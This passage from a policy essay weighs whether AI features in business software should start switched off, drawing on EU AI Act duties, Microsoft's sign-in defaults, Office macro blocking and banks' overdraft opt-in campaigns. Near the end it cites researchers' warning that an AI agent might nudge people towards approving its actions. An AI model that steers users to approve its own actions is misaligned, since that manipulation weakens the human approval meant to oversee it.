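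If some of the applicants already worked for the company, it would also have to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. French law may require more, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states protect workers more strongly. French employers with at least 50 staff must consult their works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because it had begun a pilot before the consultation had finished. The Lyon company might face a similar dispute over an assistant it had never decided to introduce.

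The company would not need an Article 27 assessment, because it is a private firm hiring a dispatcher. A town hall that ranked applicants with a high-risk assistant in 2028 would need one before its first use. It would also have to check that the system was in the EU's database, and could not use the system if it was missing. A town hall could check this when buying a recruitment system, but a manager would be unlikely to do so before typing a question into her word processor.

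### When nobody made a decision

The European duties apply even if nobody decided to deploy the AI. Under the definitions of deployer and controller, an organisation can be either without having bought the feature or read about it. If the law required an assessment before the ranking, the Lyon company broke the law when the ranking took place. It should still carry out an assessment afterwards, but this won't satisfy a duty to do so beforehand.

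Not knowing might affect the penalty, because the Court of Justice held in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) that authorities can fine a controller under the GDPR only if it broke the law intentionally or negligently. It can be negligent without realising that it is breaking the law, if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. The authority doesn't have to show that senior managers knew. A company can also be liable for what anyone does on its behalf in the course of its business, so the Lyon directors could not simply blame the depot manager.

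Whether the company was negligent might depend on the vendor's notice. If the administrator received 28 days' warning in a system meant for such warnings, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the feature. That argument would be stronger if the notice was vague or described the feature as off. In either case, the notice could later become evidence that the company should have decided whether to use the feature, even if the notice did little to prompt a decision.

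Some duties depend on what the deployer knows. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must report a serious incident once it has identified one. The Lyon company can hardly do either for an assistant it doesn't know it has. These duties will therefore apply more often to an organisation that monitors its AI carefully than to one that doesn't, although failing to monitor a high-risk system is itself a breach.

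Under the American guidance, a duty is less likely to arise at all. If an agency makes no purchase and the product is exempt, M-25-22 doesn't require the agency to test the new feature. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company using it breaks no law by missing the decision to deploy. European law protects applicants better on paper, because the company owes them the same duties however it acquired the assistant. But if nobody at the company knows about those duties, nobody will stop to meet them before ranking applicants. The duties may matter mainly months later, when a rejected applicant asks how the company chose.

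### Why European defaults differ

The AI Act is a poor explanation for why vendors often leave AI off by default in Europe when they switch it on elsewhere. Its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and it has no general rule that vendors must leave AI features off. Several of the more cautious defaults also cover Britain or Switzerland, where the Act isn't law.

Microsoft seems to have based its default for Claude more on its own contracts than on the law. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data to the United States if they use approved safeguards, such as standard contract terms. Microsoft promises more than this under its EU Data Boundary, and the default for Claude changed along with the plan to move Claude's processing inside the boundary. The law may still have mattered indirectly, because customers wanted that promise partly because they were concerned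 about data transfers.

Neither the boundary nor the law explains the default in Britain well, since Britain was never inside the boundary and its privacy law derives from the GDPR. Microsoft may have grouped Britain with the EU for convenience.

Microsoft excluded the European Economic Area, but not Britain or Switzerland, from the automatic installation of the Copilot app. Competition law explains this better than privacy, which would probably have led Microsoft to treat Britain like its neighbours. The EU has designated Windows as a service subject to its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. On 12 September 2025, the day Microsoft announced the installations, the European Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments to sell Office without Teams, its video-meeting program, at a lower price. Microsoft had just spent two years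 under investigation in Europe for bundling one product with another. However, it doesn't appear to have explained the exclusion, and the shared date may be a coincidence.

Privacy law probably did more to shape Gmail's "smart features", which are off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids third parties from intercepting or storing messages without consent, and it has covered web-based email since December 2020. Japan also has strict rules on the secrecy of communications, so laws of this kind fit the list of countries better than the GDPR does. Google introduced the current smart features setting at about the time the EU's rules changed.

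Where the law requires consent, a vendor can't obtain it through a setting that is already on. The Court of Justice decided this in the 2019 Planet49 case, which concerned a website checkbox that the company had ticked in advance. Leaving the box ticked didn't count as consent, because the user might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box.

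## When a protective default holds and when it is undone

A law can require a vendor to leave a feature off by default, but it usually lets the vendor ask customers to turn it on. Companies and regulators have made safer settings the default before, with very different results. Microsoft turned on a stronger form of sign-in for millions of organisations, and most of them kept it. American regulators required a costly kind of overdraft to be off by default, and within months nearly half of the customers who overdrew most at a group of large banks had opted back in.

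### Stronger sign-in for organisations

*Multi-factor authentication* requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Microsoft began requiring it for personal accounts in 2013. Microsoft (2023) explained that it couldn't do the same for organisations because they controlled their own account policies. It advertised the feature and then stopped charging for it, but neither step increased adoption much. In October 2019 it introduced "security defaults", which turned on multi-factor authentication for new tenants.

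| Period | What Microsoft had done | Share of organisations' users with multi-factor sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted it | 0.7% |
| About a year after the 2018 change | Made it free | 1.8% |
| After 2019 | Turned it on for new tenants | More than 25% |
| November 2023 | Began turning it on for existing tenants | Just over 37% |

These figures all come from Microsoft's internal data, and the company acknowledges that the move to home working during the pandemic also contributed to the rise. Estimates of earlier use depend on how it is counted, but the rise is large even from 9%, which Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, gave as the most optimistic measure.

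More than 80% of new tenants kept the default, as did more than 94% of the existing tenants that received it. Some tenants opted out because they wanted more security. Weinert, who worked on sign-in security at Microsoft, reported that only a few hundred of the first 60,000 or so new tenants had opted out, mostly to use a more advanced tool that lets an organisation write its own sign-in rules.

Microsoft says that tenants with the default have 80% fewer account break-ins than tenants without it. This comparison probably overstates the default's effect. When Microsoft extended the default to existing customers, it began with those that didn't use older programs that can't ask for a second proof of identity. Microsoft's data linked blocking such programs to a 67% lower risk of a break-in, so many of the tenants it left out were already at higher risk.

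There is better evidence that multi-factor sign-in itself works. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it. What that figure implies depends on how many accounts lacked it overall. If three quarters did, and multi-factor sign-in made no difference, about 75% of hacked accounts would lack it too. Under the same assumption, a figure of 99.9% implies that an account without it was over 300 times as likely to be hacked. People who use it may be more careful in other ways, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

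Microsoft selected existing tenants that had never changed their security settings, an approach similar to GitHub's, but it did more than GitHub to get their attention. Besides sending an email and a Message Center notice, it showed Global Administrators a prompt at sign-in, which they could accept, refuse or postpone for up to 14 days. A prompt like this reaches administrators who never read notices. In 2023, Microsoft gave customers 90 days' notice of a further set of sign-in policies, six times the notice it gave for the models that OpenAI runs itself. During those 90 days, the software recorded what each policy would have done but did not enforce it.

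Nobody who could show these administrators a message wanted them to turn the protection off. Staff might complain about the extra step, but no company lost revenue from it. Even so, Microsoft did not rely on the default everywhere. It says it made multi-factor sign-in compulsory for several of its administrator sites in October 2024.

### Macros from the internet

A macro is a small program inside a document that can save hours of repetitive work. Criminals used to email documents with harmful macros and persuade people to click the button that let the macros run. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. People now see a warning with a "Learn More" button that opens an article about the risk, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

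Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that criminals' use of macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* attributed the fall almost entirely to Microsoft.

That is hard to accept in full, because many users got lasting protection only after the measured fall. Microsoft started introducing the block in April, withdrew it briefly in July and brought it back on 27 July for customers who get new features first (The Stack, 2022). Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint, quoted by Dataconomy (2022), thought attackers had begun looking for ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, quoted on Proofpoint's website, suspected several causes,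 including closer attention to macros across the industry.

A year later, criminals had almost stopped using macros, according to Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023). They had switched to attachments that could get past the block, such as disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcuts, and Proofpoint recorded a 175% rise in these. Wixey, writing for the security company Sophos, described a similar shift. The block closed one route into people's computers, but we can't tell how many fewer victims there were, because none of these figures counts successful attacks.

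The attackers opposed this default and could reach users by email, but they couldn't put the old button back in Office, so they tried other file types. A vendor that opposes a default on its own product can design the button as it likes.

### How banks undid the overdraft rule

When a customer of an American bank spends more than her account holds, the bank may cover the payment and charge her a fee. In *When Nudges Fail*, law professor Lauren Willis (2013) examined what happened when regulators tried to protect people from these fees. She cites 2006 figures showing that the typical card payment that led to a fee was about $20 and the typical fee was $27. For a customer who repays within a week, that equals an annual interest rate of more than 7,000% (27/20 × 365/7 × 100 ≈ 7,039). The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of the fees.

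In 2010 the Federal Reserve changed the default for overdraft fees, citing the research on automatic pension enrolment. A bank could charge these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had actively agreed. The Federal Reserve expected banks to look for ways around the rule, so it made them explain the fees in a separate notice, offer the same account terms to customers who refused, and send a confirmation to those who agreed. The rule did not cover cheques or regular payments.

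Banks responded by asking customers repeatedly, through letters, emails, cash-machine screens, phone calls to those who often overdrew, and staff stationed beside the machines. Some customers couldn't reach their online accounts until they answered, and saying no didn't stop the requests. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to end the marketing.

Banks also made new customers tick a box on the application form to either accept or refuse overdrafts, so these customers could no longer keep the protective default by doing nothing. Banks used their permission to ask existing customers before the rule began. Because these customers still had overdrafts, banks could urge them not to "lose" their protection. One bank employee said almost everyone agreed when told their account would stay the same.

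Many customers misunderstood the choice. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, found that nearly two-thirds of those who agreed wanted to avoid bouncing cheques, which the rule didn't affect. About 60% wanted to avoid a fee for refused card payments, although no such fee existed. In a survey by the Pew Charitable Trusts, over half of the people who had paid one of the fees in the past year didn't believe they had ever agreed to them.

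The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, later sued the bank TCF, alleging that it asked existing customers whether they wanted their card to "continue to work as it does today". It allegedly asked new customers about overdrafts straight after terms they had to accept, because its tests had shown that this more than doubled the number who agreed. Managers of larger branches could earn up to $7,000 in bonuses. About 66% of TCF's customers had agreed by mid-2014, more than three times the rate at other banks. TCF settled, paying $25 million to customers as well as a penalty, according to CFPB's *TCF National Bank*.

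### Who left the protective default

The CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) used records from several large banks to compare customers by how often they had overdrawn, or had a payment returned, in the six months before the rule took full effect. The last two columns show how their average fees changed over the next six months.

| Overdrawn or returned payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Agreed to the fees by December 2010 | Change in fees, if they agreed | Change in fees, if they did not |
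|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | Not given | Not given |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% | +$8 | −$12 |

About 85% of accounts stayed with the default, but most of them belonged to people who hadn't overdrawn and had little to lose either way. The customers regulators most wanted to protect were four times as likely to leave the default as those who hadn't overdrawn.

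Willis's conclusion that the default had failed dramatically in its aim of helping these people seems too harsh. More than half of the heaviest overdrafters kept the protection, and over six months their fees fell by $347 more than the fees of those who gave it up. The CFPB warns that this may overstate the benefit, since people who expected to overdraw again may have been more likely to give up the protection. Even half that amount is a lot for someone who is often short of money.

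The share of heavy overdrafters who agreed to the fees also varied between banks, averaging 16% at the two banks with the lowest rates and 66% at the two with the highest. All four banks had the same default and were subject to the same law. Their customers may have differed, but the banks' own efforts probably explain part of the gap. A trade association of smaller banks reported that about 60% of customers had agreed at member banks that offered the choice.

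### Willis's four conditions

Automatic pension enrolment works partly because employers and pension companies generally benefit when employees stay enrolled. Banks lose money when customers stay with the overdraft default. From this comparison and others, Willis derives four conditions under which a protective default is unlikely to hold:

1. A firm opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on undoing it.
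2. The firm can reach people when they are able to change the setting.
3. People find the choice confusing.
4. People are unsure what they want.

Credit cards show most clearly that the firm's motive matters. At about the same time, another American rule stopped card companies from charging for spending above the credit limit unless the customer had agreed. The companies disliked this default too, but the law also limited the fee, usually to no more than $35 a month. Most didn't campaign to get customers to agree, because they decided the remaining revenue wasn't worth it.

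A firm may be able to reach people even if it doesn't run the process through which they choose. When Sweden gave citizens a low-cost default fund for part of their pension, the government handled the process of choosing a fund, but fund companies advertised heavily. Those with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away from the default.

Confusion and uncertainty can lead people either to keep a default or to give it up. Unsure pension savers accept the default because it is the only advice they have, while confused bank customers accepted the bank's advice instead. Willis expects bank employees, who understand the product, to have overdrafts on their own accounts only if they want them. Similarly, a legal default has little effect on which surname people use after marriage, because most have already decided.

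### Leaving a default without understanding it

*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) disputes researchers' frequent assumption that people who change a setting know why they are doing it. The paper separates the effort of changing a setting, such as ticking a box, from the effort of finding out which setting is better, such as predicting next year's overdrafts. When the first is easy and the second is hard, as in this example, people may leave the default without learning what they are giving up. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this *uninformed opt-out*. They use "opting out" to mean leaving any default, so a customer who agrees to overdraft fees opts out of the protective default.

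Their numerical example also fits an AI feature that starts off. Suppose that turning it on would leave 60% of firms worse off by 10 units and 40% better off by 20, and that changing the setting costs 1. A firm that knows these odds, but not which group it belongs to, can expect to gain:

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 1

Every uninformed firm therefore turns the feature on, even though most of them lose by it. A firm that investigates turns it on only if it would benefit, so its expected gain is 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6. Investigating is worth 6.6, the difference between this and the expected gain of an uninformed firm. If investigating would cost more than that in staff time and legal advice, the sensible choice is to turn the feature on without it.

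A regulator could make the feature harder to turn on. If changing the setting cost more than 2, uninformed firms would leave the feature off. But they would know no more about whether it suited them, and in this example the average firm would be slightly worse off than if it had guessed. The case for such an obstacle is much stronger if marketing has misled firms about the odds.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think many customers agreed to overdraft fees because they were uninformed and held false beliefs, which the banks encouraged by advertising "peace of mind". The surveys support this, but some customers who often run out of money before payday may know exactly what an overdraft costs and still want one for emergencies.

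### Europe's search-engine choice screens

Regulators can also remove a default and make people choose. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google for tying its search engine to Android phones. From March 2020 Google showed people in Europe a list of search engines when they set up a new Android device. At first its rivals had to bid for places on the list, but since September 2021 places have been free.

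The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo estimated that the European measures reduced Google's share of mobile searches by less than one percentage point. They estimated a loss of more than ten points in Russia, where regulators had also acted against Google's defaults and many people already knew and liked a strong local rival, Yandex.

The European result fits the search-engine experiment, in which almost everyone kept Google when the researchers made them choose. Most people seem to have had a clear preference, which Willis's fourth condition excludes, so the result doesn't mean that Google talked them out of a protective setting. The design of the screens may also have contributed, because people saw them only on new devices and the early auctions kept some rivals off the list.

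Most organisations probably have weaker opinions about a new AI feature than most people have about Google. A choice screen for administrators could therefore have a larger effect than the European one did, but the result would depend more on the vendor's wording.

### If AI features had to start off

Suppose a rule required AI features in business software to be off by default, and the surveying practice's video service added a meeting summariser under that rule.

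The vendor would want the firm to turn the feature on, but how strongly would depend on how the vendor charges. If the price already includes the summariser, the vendor earns nothing extra from each summary and has to pay for the computing. It benefits only if customers who use AI are more willing to renew or to accept the next price rise. A vendor that charges for each task an AI agent completes is more like a bank that charges overdraft fees, because it loses revenue from every customer that leaves the agent off. If vendors behave as the card companies did, they will campaign hardest for the features they charge for by use and may not campaign for some of the others.

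Vendors can reach their customers even more easily than the banks could. A bank had to telephone people or prompt them at a cash machine, while the surveyors see the video service on their screens every day. After each meeting it could offer to summarise the next one, with "maybe later" as the only way to decline, as in some of the apps that Beignon and colleagues collected. If any employee can accept for their own account, the firm may have AI notes within a week, even if the feature was off by default.

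The choice is also confusing. An office manager may know what a meeting summary is but not which company's computers will process the recording, or which of several settings controls it. A vendor could make this worse by copying TCF's alleged method and putting the question among the terms a customer has to accept at renewal.

Preferences vary more in how settled they are. A hospital that has forbidden AI to process patients' records has a clear preference. The surveyors want to stop typing minutes and to keep their clients' affairs private, but they have probably never weighed one against the other.

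For a firm like this, all four conditions seem to hold. Willis's account predicts that vendors will prompt such firms repeatedly, in wording that makes refusal feel like missing out, and that many firms will turn the feature on without knowing what it does with their data. The overdraft comparison is weaker in one respect. Banks concentrated on the customers who overdrew most because they brought in the most revenue, and those customers also suffered the most harm. A vendor's revenue depends on how many people use its AI and how much they use it, which is not as closely linked to how sensitive their work is.

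### One administrator in place of 200 customers

A serious objection to this prediction is that each bank customer faced the bank alone, whereas an employee has an administrator who can decide for everyone. If only the administrator can turn the summariser on, and she can also hide the invitations, she can end the whole campaign with one setting. She may also have IT colleagues or a lawyer to ask. Willis's own reasoning suggests that neither defaults nor marketing easily sway people who understand their options. Microsoft's sign-in figures also show that most organisations will leave a protective default in place, although no vendor was asking them to change that one.

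However, the administrator can hide prompts only if the vendor gives her a way to, and on Google's cheaper business plans she can't even turn off Gemini in Gmail. Staff who can't turn a feature on may still see a message that their administrator hasn't enabled it, which makes her look like the obstacle. If a dozen surveyors complain, she may give in without hearing from the vendor.

An administrator also gives the vendor more reason to try persuasion. A bank had to win over 200 customers one at a time, while a vendor that persuades one office manager gets all 200 surveyors. The vendor can therefore justify much more effort, including a call from a salesperson, to persuade her than any bank spent on one account holder.

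Belonging to an organisation also does not always protect people from a party that opposes the default. In almost every American state, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who are careless in their duties. But directors draft the changes to a company's rules and decide when shareholders vote on them, and Willis cites research that found 99 of the 100 largest companies had waived the right to these damages. A vendor similarly writes the question an administrator is asked and chooses when the administrator sees it.

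A rule that AI features start switched off would probably hold best in large organisations with specialist staff and a switch that blocks prompts. It would be much weaker at a firm where the office manager runs the software between other jobs. Such firms are also the most likely to miss a feature that is on by default, so they have the most to gain from the rule, but they may be the first to lose its protection.

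A vendor could test this among tenants where a feature is off by randomly varying how often people see prompts and whether the administrator can hide them. It would then record how many tenants have the feature on after a month and after a year. If Willis's conditions apply to organisations, more prompts should lead many more tenants to turn the feature on, even where administrators can hide the prompts. If administrators do provide protection, extra prompts should make little difference where administrators can hide them.

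The number of tenants that turn a feature on would not be enough to show whether the default had failed, because many may want the feature. The vendor would also need to ask the people who turned it on what data the feature uses, where that data is processed and whether they knew they could refuse. An administrator who can answer, and who has given the feature to 15 people for a trial, has made a deployment decision. One who can't answer, and who clicked to make a banner go away, has given up the default without making that decision, as many bank customers did in 2010.

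Microsoft's records from the months when Claude was off by default in the EU and Britain could already show how many customers turned it on, how large those organisations were and whether they limited it to particular groups. The British figures would be easier to interpret, because concern about the EU Data Boundary may have discouraged EU customers from turning it on. Once the default changes on 9 December, new figures will no longer show how many customers would have turned Claude on themselves.

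## Whether rules should target defaults or adoption

A government that wanted organisations to decide before they use AI could place the duty on vendors or on the organisations themselves. It could regulate a feature's default setting, for example by requiring Google to leave email summaries off until a customer turns them on. Or it could require organisations to take certain steps before they use a feature, whatever its default, as EU law does for some sensitive uses. It could also do both, but each kind of rule has drawbacks, and they fail in different cases.

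### A few vendors and millions of customers

By January 2025 more than 10 million businesses had used Google Workspace, and Google chose the defaults for all of them. An inspector could enforce a rule about defaults by opening a new account and looking at the settings, whereas enforcing a rule about adoption would require asking each customer whether they had reviewed the feature.

Many organisations would have little to show that they had decided to deploy an AI feature. In IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, which covered 602 organisations, only 38% required approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% in the previous year's study, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Only 32% had a finished AI policy, while 33% were still writing one and 35% had none, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026).

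All of these organisations had suffered a breach, so they aren't typical. IBM's researchers also drew a new sample each year, so the fall from 45% doesn't mean that any particular company dropped its approvals. But the researchers thought their sample leaned towards organisations with better-developed security and privacy programmes. Small firms without security staff probably did no better.

Even deliberate AI projects often go unreviewed. In an Ernst & Young poll of 500 American executives, 52% of departments' AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight, according to TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch*. A feature that arrives in an update probably gets even less attention, because nobody started a project to adopt it.

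Leaving the work to customers also means that each of them repeats it. If 1,000 firms each spend three hours finding out whose computers process the recordings from a new meeting summariser, they spend 3,000 hours in total on a question the vendor could have answered once.

A rule on defaults would have to define an AI feature, though, which is hard because spam filters use AI too. If they had to be off by default, an office that never opened its settings would get more fraudulent email. Lawmakers would need exemptions, and vendors would argue that their new assistants qualified. A vendor that loses money from the default can also prompt customers until they opt in, as the banks did with overdrafts. And some firms would miss out on features they wanted, like the 102 in the earlier model that wanted the summariser but never looked at the setting.

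### What only the organisation knows

The case for a rule on adoption starts from the fact that harm depends heavily on use, and a vendor can't tell whether a customer will use its assistant to write a parish council's minutes or to rank job applicants.

One broker-dealer's email monitoring went beyond its approved list of phrases. The new language software flagged millions of items, far more than the company had staff to check. According to TechTarget, the company shut the system down but still had to review those emails for violations. The software may have worked exactly as its maker intended, but only the broker-dealer knew what it had approved and how many reviewers it employed.

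A duty on adoption can also cover changes in use that don't involve a default. For example, the surveying practice might start by using the summariser for minutes of site meetings and a year later use it for disciplinary hearings, which would change the risk without changing any setting.

However, an organisation that overlooks a new assistant is also likely to overlook the duty to assess it, as the transport company in Lyon did. The vendor is also the first to know some facts that are the same for every customer, such as whether a feature runs without being asked, which companies receive the data and whether it can send email. Customers should judge their own use of a feature because only they can, but that does not justify the vendor starting it before they have done so.

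### How well organisations review AI

If most reviews are a formality, a default that skips them does less damage than it appears to, and a law requiring more reviews achieves less. The best evidence comes from American local government, where officials buy software through formal procedures.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with employees of seven cities. Large purchases went through a competitive process involving lawyers and IT specialists. Employees could often get free or cheap AI without that process, because they could buy anything below a certain price with a purchasing card. The city then accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. A procurement director explained that the thresholds exist to reserve attention for the riskiest projects, with price as the measure of risk. An assistant bundled into an office suite at no extra charge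 would therefore count as having no risk.

When IT staff reviewed a product, they usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility, but not whether it worked, since reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that somebody has programmed it correctly. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could try products that vendors kept behind a paywall, and once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. Employees did refuse AI products, but the refusals they described most readily were about cost. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

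Reviewers also depend on what vendors tell them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete. They examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some vendors saw the form as marketing, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list.

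Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Sixteen forms got top marks for this, while 22 got the lowest mark for information about training data. One vendor wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". So customers learned most about intended uses, which they could have worked out themselves, and least about what only the vendor knew.

Neither study compared AI that organisations had reviewed with AI they hadn't, so the studies don't show how much harm a review prevents. They do show that many assessments are based on little information. But some parts of a deployment decision don't require much. A city can put someone in charge of the tool, limit a trial to 15 people or wait six months without knowing anything about the model's training data, and even a poor assessment gives it an occasion to do so.

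### The case for leaving features on

Waiting for approval delays useful changes, and FedRAMP, the American programme that checks the security of cloud services used by federal agencies, has changed its rules for this reason. Vendors used to need permission before making a significant change to an approved service, a process that FedRAMP calls a "devastating bottleneck" for new technology. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that vendors could give notice instead. FedRAMP expected this to reduce the burden on agencies and give the government the latest capabilities sooner. The permission rule had also been one of the biggest reasons vendors built separate government versions of their products.

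FedRAMP gave no figures for the delays, but its job is security, so it has little reason to exaggerate the delays its own checks cause. In *Significant Change Notifications*, the pilot version of the new rules, FedRAMP expects officials who authorise a service to account for the risk that its vendor will change it. The officials still decide, but they make one broad decision at the start, much like a manager who deliberately enables GitHub's policy for new models.

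Switching features on by default makes a difference only for companies that never said whether they preferred speed or caution.

### Staff who use their own AI

Employers have another reason to welcome built-in AI. Staff without an assistant at work may paste a client's letter into a free chatbot on a personal account. This is called *shadow AI*, the use of AI for work without the organisation's approval.

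Employees often use AI tools that their employer did not provide. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%), 44% admitted breaking their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

Survey figures on unsanctioned AI use depend a good deal on the question asked. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves. In a survey of about 500 healthcare workers for Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for healthcare, only 17% admitted using unauthorised tools.

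Respondents to the healthcare survey were asked specifically about unauthorised tools, but an employee who uses a tool she found herself may not be breaking any rule, and she may not know whether she is. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved.

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring traffic to AI apps, found that approved assistants draw people away from personal ones to some extent. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal apps, would have had 300 a year later, 141 of them with personal apps. On these rough figures, the number of people using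 personal apps nearly doubled even though their share fell. That number might have risen further without the managed accounts.

Many people use both their employer's AI tools and their own for work. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in which 88% of those with AI from their employer also used personal AI tools for work. Netskope puts the overlap at only 9%, perhaps because it can't see what people do on their own phones.

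Employees' reasons for using unapproved AI tools suggest that having an assistant doesn't always stop them from doing so. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 45% of those who had used unapproved tools mainly wanted to work faster, and 24% mainly wanted something better than the approved tools. A survey in the Journal of Accountancy found that 52% of employees had approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

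Switching from a free chatbot to an office platform's built-in assistant still helps, because the vendor's business contract then governs what happens to the client's letter. An employer that has never looked at its settings gets this benefit only if the assistant is on by default. However, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) counts AI features inside office platforms as one of the channels of shadow AI. If nobody approved the assistant, an employee who switches to it works under a better contract, but her employer may know no more than before about what she is doing.

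The argument also applies only to some features. Someone who would otherwise ask a chatbot on her phone for help can use a button in her word processor instead. Software that summarises every email before she asks doesn't replace anything she was doing on her phone. Shadow AI is therefore a reason to make an assistant available by default, but a much weaker reason to let it process data without being asked.

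### Six possible rules

Under an off-until-enabled rule, a vendor may release a feature, but it does nothing in a customer's tenant until an administrator turns it on. Aelin Golsarry, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, wants AI in business software to work this way, and Marks & Clerk suggests it as a contract term. A 2024 US government memo came close to this rule for federal purchases by telling agencies to make contractors give notice and get acceptance before adding new AI features, according to Crowell & Moring. Memos issued in 2025 rescinded it, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and agencies now only have to consider asking for notice.

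A rule requiring **active choice by a date** would make the vendor ask an administrator to decide by a deadline. Unless the vendor suspends the service, which no one would want for a clinic's email, it still needs a default for customers that don't answer in time. If the feature then turns on, the rule amounts to a notice period with a better reminder, and if it stays off, to an off default with a reminder. GitHub has considered requiring an explicit decision on its policy for new models, but a law requiring one for AI features seems to be only a theoretical possibility. The main attraction of such a rule is that it would get administrators' attention, as Microsoft's sign-in prompt does.

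**On after a notice period.** Vendors already switch features on after a notice period, but they choose its length. Microsoft, for example, gave customers 15 days before turning on the models that OpenAI runs itself. FedRAMP's new rules show how a regulator could set the period. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a vendor must announce a "transformative" change at least 30 business days ahead, or about six weeks, and confirm its final plans at least ten business days ahead. The vendor must explain the effect on customers, including any settings they will need to manage, and supply the notice in a form that software can read, so a bank could sort such notices automatically. The rules cover only services that FedRAMP has certified, and they don't determine whether a feature starts on or off.

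A rule could set the default according to what a feature does. A feature would have to be off by default if it processes data unasked, sends data to a company that didn't receive it before, or takes actions such as sending email. Other features could be on by default. FedRAMP makes a similar distinction for notices. It counts a new AI capability as transformative if the capability brings in a new outside service or trains on agencies' data. But a vendor that adds a model to an approved AI service, without exposing data to new services, need only report it within ten business days afterwards. Nobody appears to have proposed a law that uses these tests to set defaults, although GitHub's exclusions work in a comparable way.

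Under this rule, a button that summarises an open document could be on by default, but Gmail's automatic summaries could not. Claude would have been off by default when Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor. The tests would miss a new model that runs on the same computers as the old one but behaves quite differently. Vendors would also look for loopholes. For example, a vendor might treat a single click on "try it" as a request for summaries of every future email.

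For features that take actions, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests regulating the interface through which people control the AI. The researchers examined 22 AI agents and found designs that a law could require, such as a way to interrupt the agent and user-set rules for when it must ask for approval. These rules would override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. An assistant could then be on but unable to send anything until someone approved. The researchers warn that an agent might nudge people towards approving.

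A rule could require **an off switch that survives updates**, though this would help only customers that use it. The switch would have to stop the processing as well as hide the feature, and the vendor would have to carry over the customer's choice whenever it renamed, merged or replaced the setting. Justin Henkel, head of security at the software company SolarWinds, told TechTarget that customers should also check that no leftover logging or storage continues. Under such a rule, the company in Chicago that had left Claude off would have kept it off when Microsoft retired the old setting.

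A rule could require vendors to supply risk information before a feature can run. Marks & Clerk suggests a contract term requiring vendors to say whether a feature would be high-risk under laws such as the AI Act. Open questions, like those on the GovAI forms, let vendors answer "high accuracy" without giving a number. A law could instead require specific facts, such as which companies receive the data, how long they keep it and how often the feature made mistakes in a named test. Vendors might also be more candid in a compulsory, confidential document than in a voluntary one that competitors can read. Kuehnert and colleagues describe an agency that got imperfect but honest answers because the vendor trusted the agency not to use them against it.

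### What organisations can do themselves

An organisation doesn't have to wait for such rules. Where the vendor offers a standing policy for new features, the organisation can set it to "disabled" and approve features one at a time. The policy needs an owner who answers requests quickly, because if staff wait two months for a summariser, some will use one on their phones instead.

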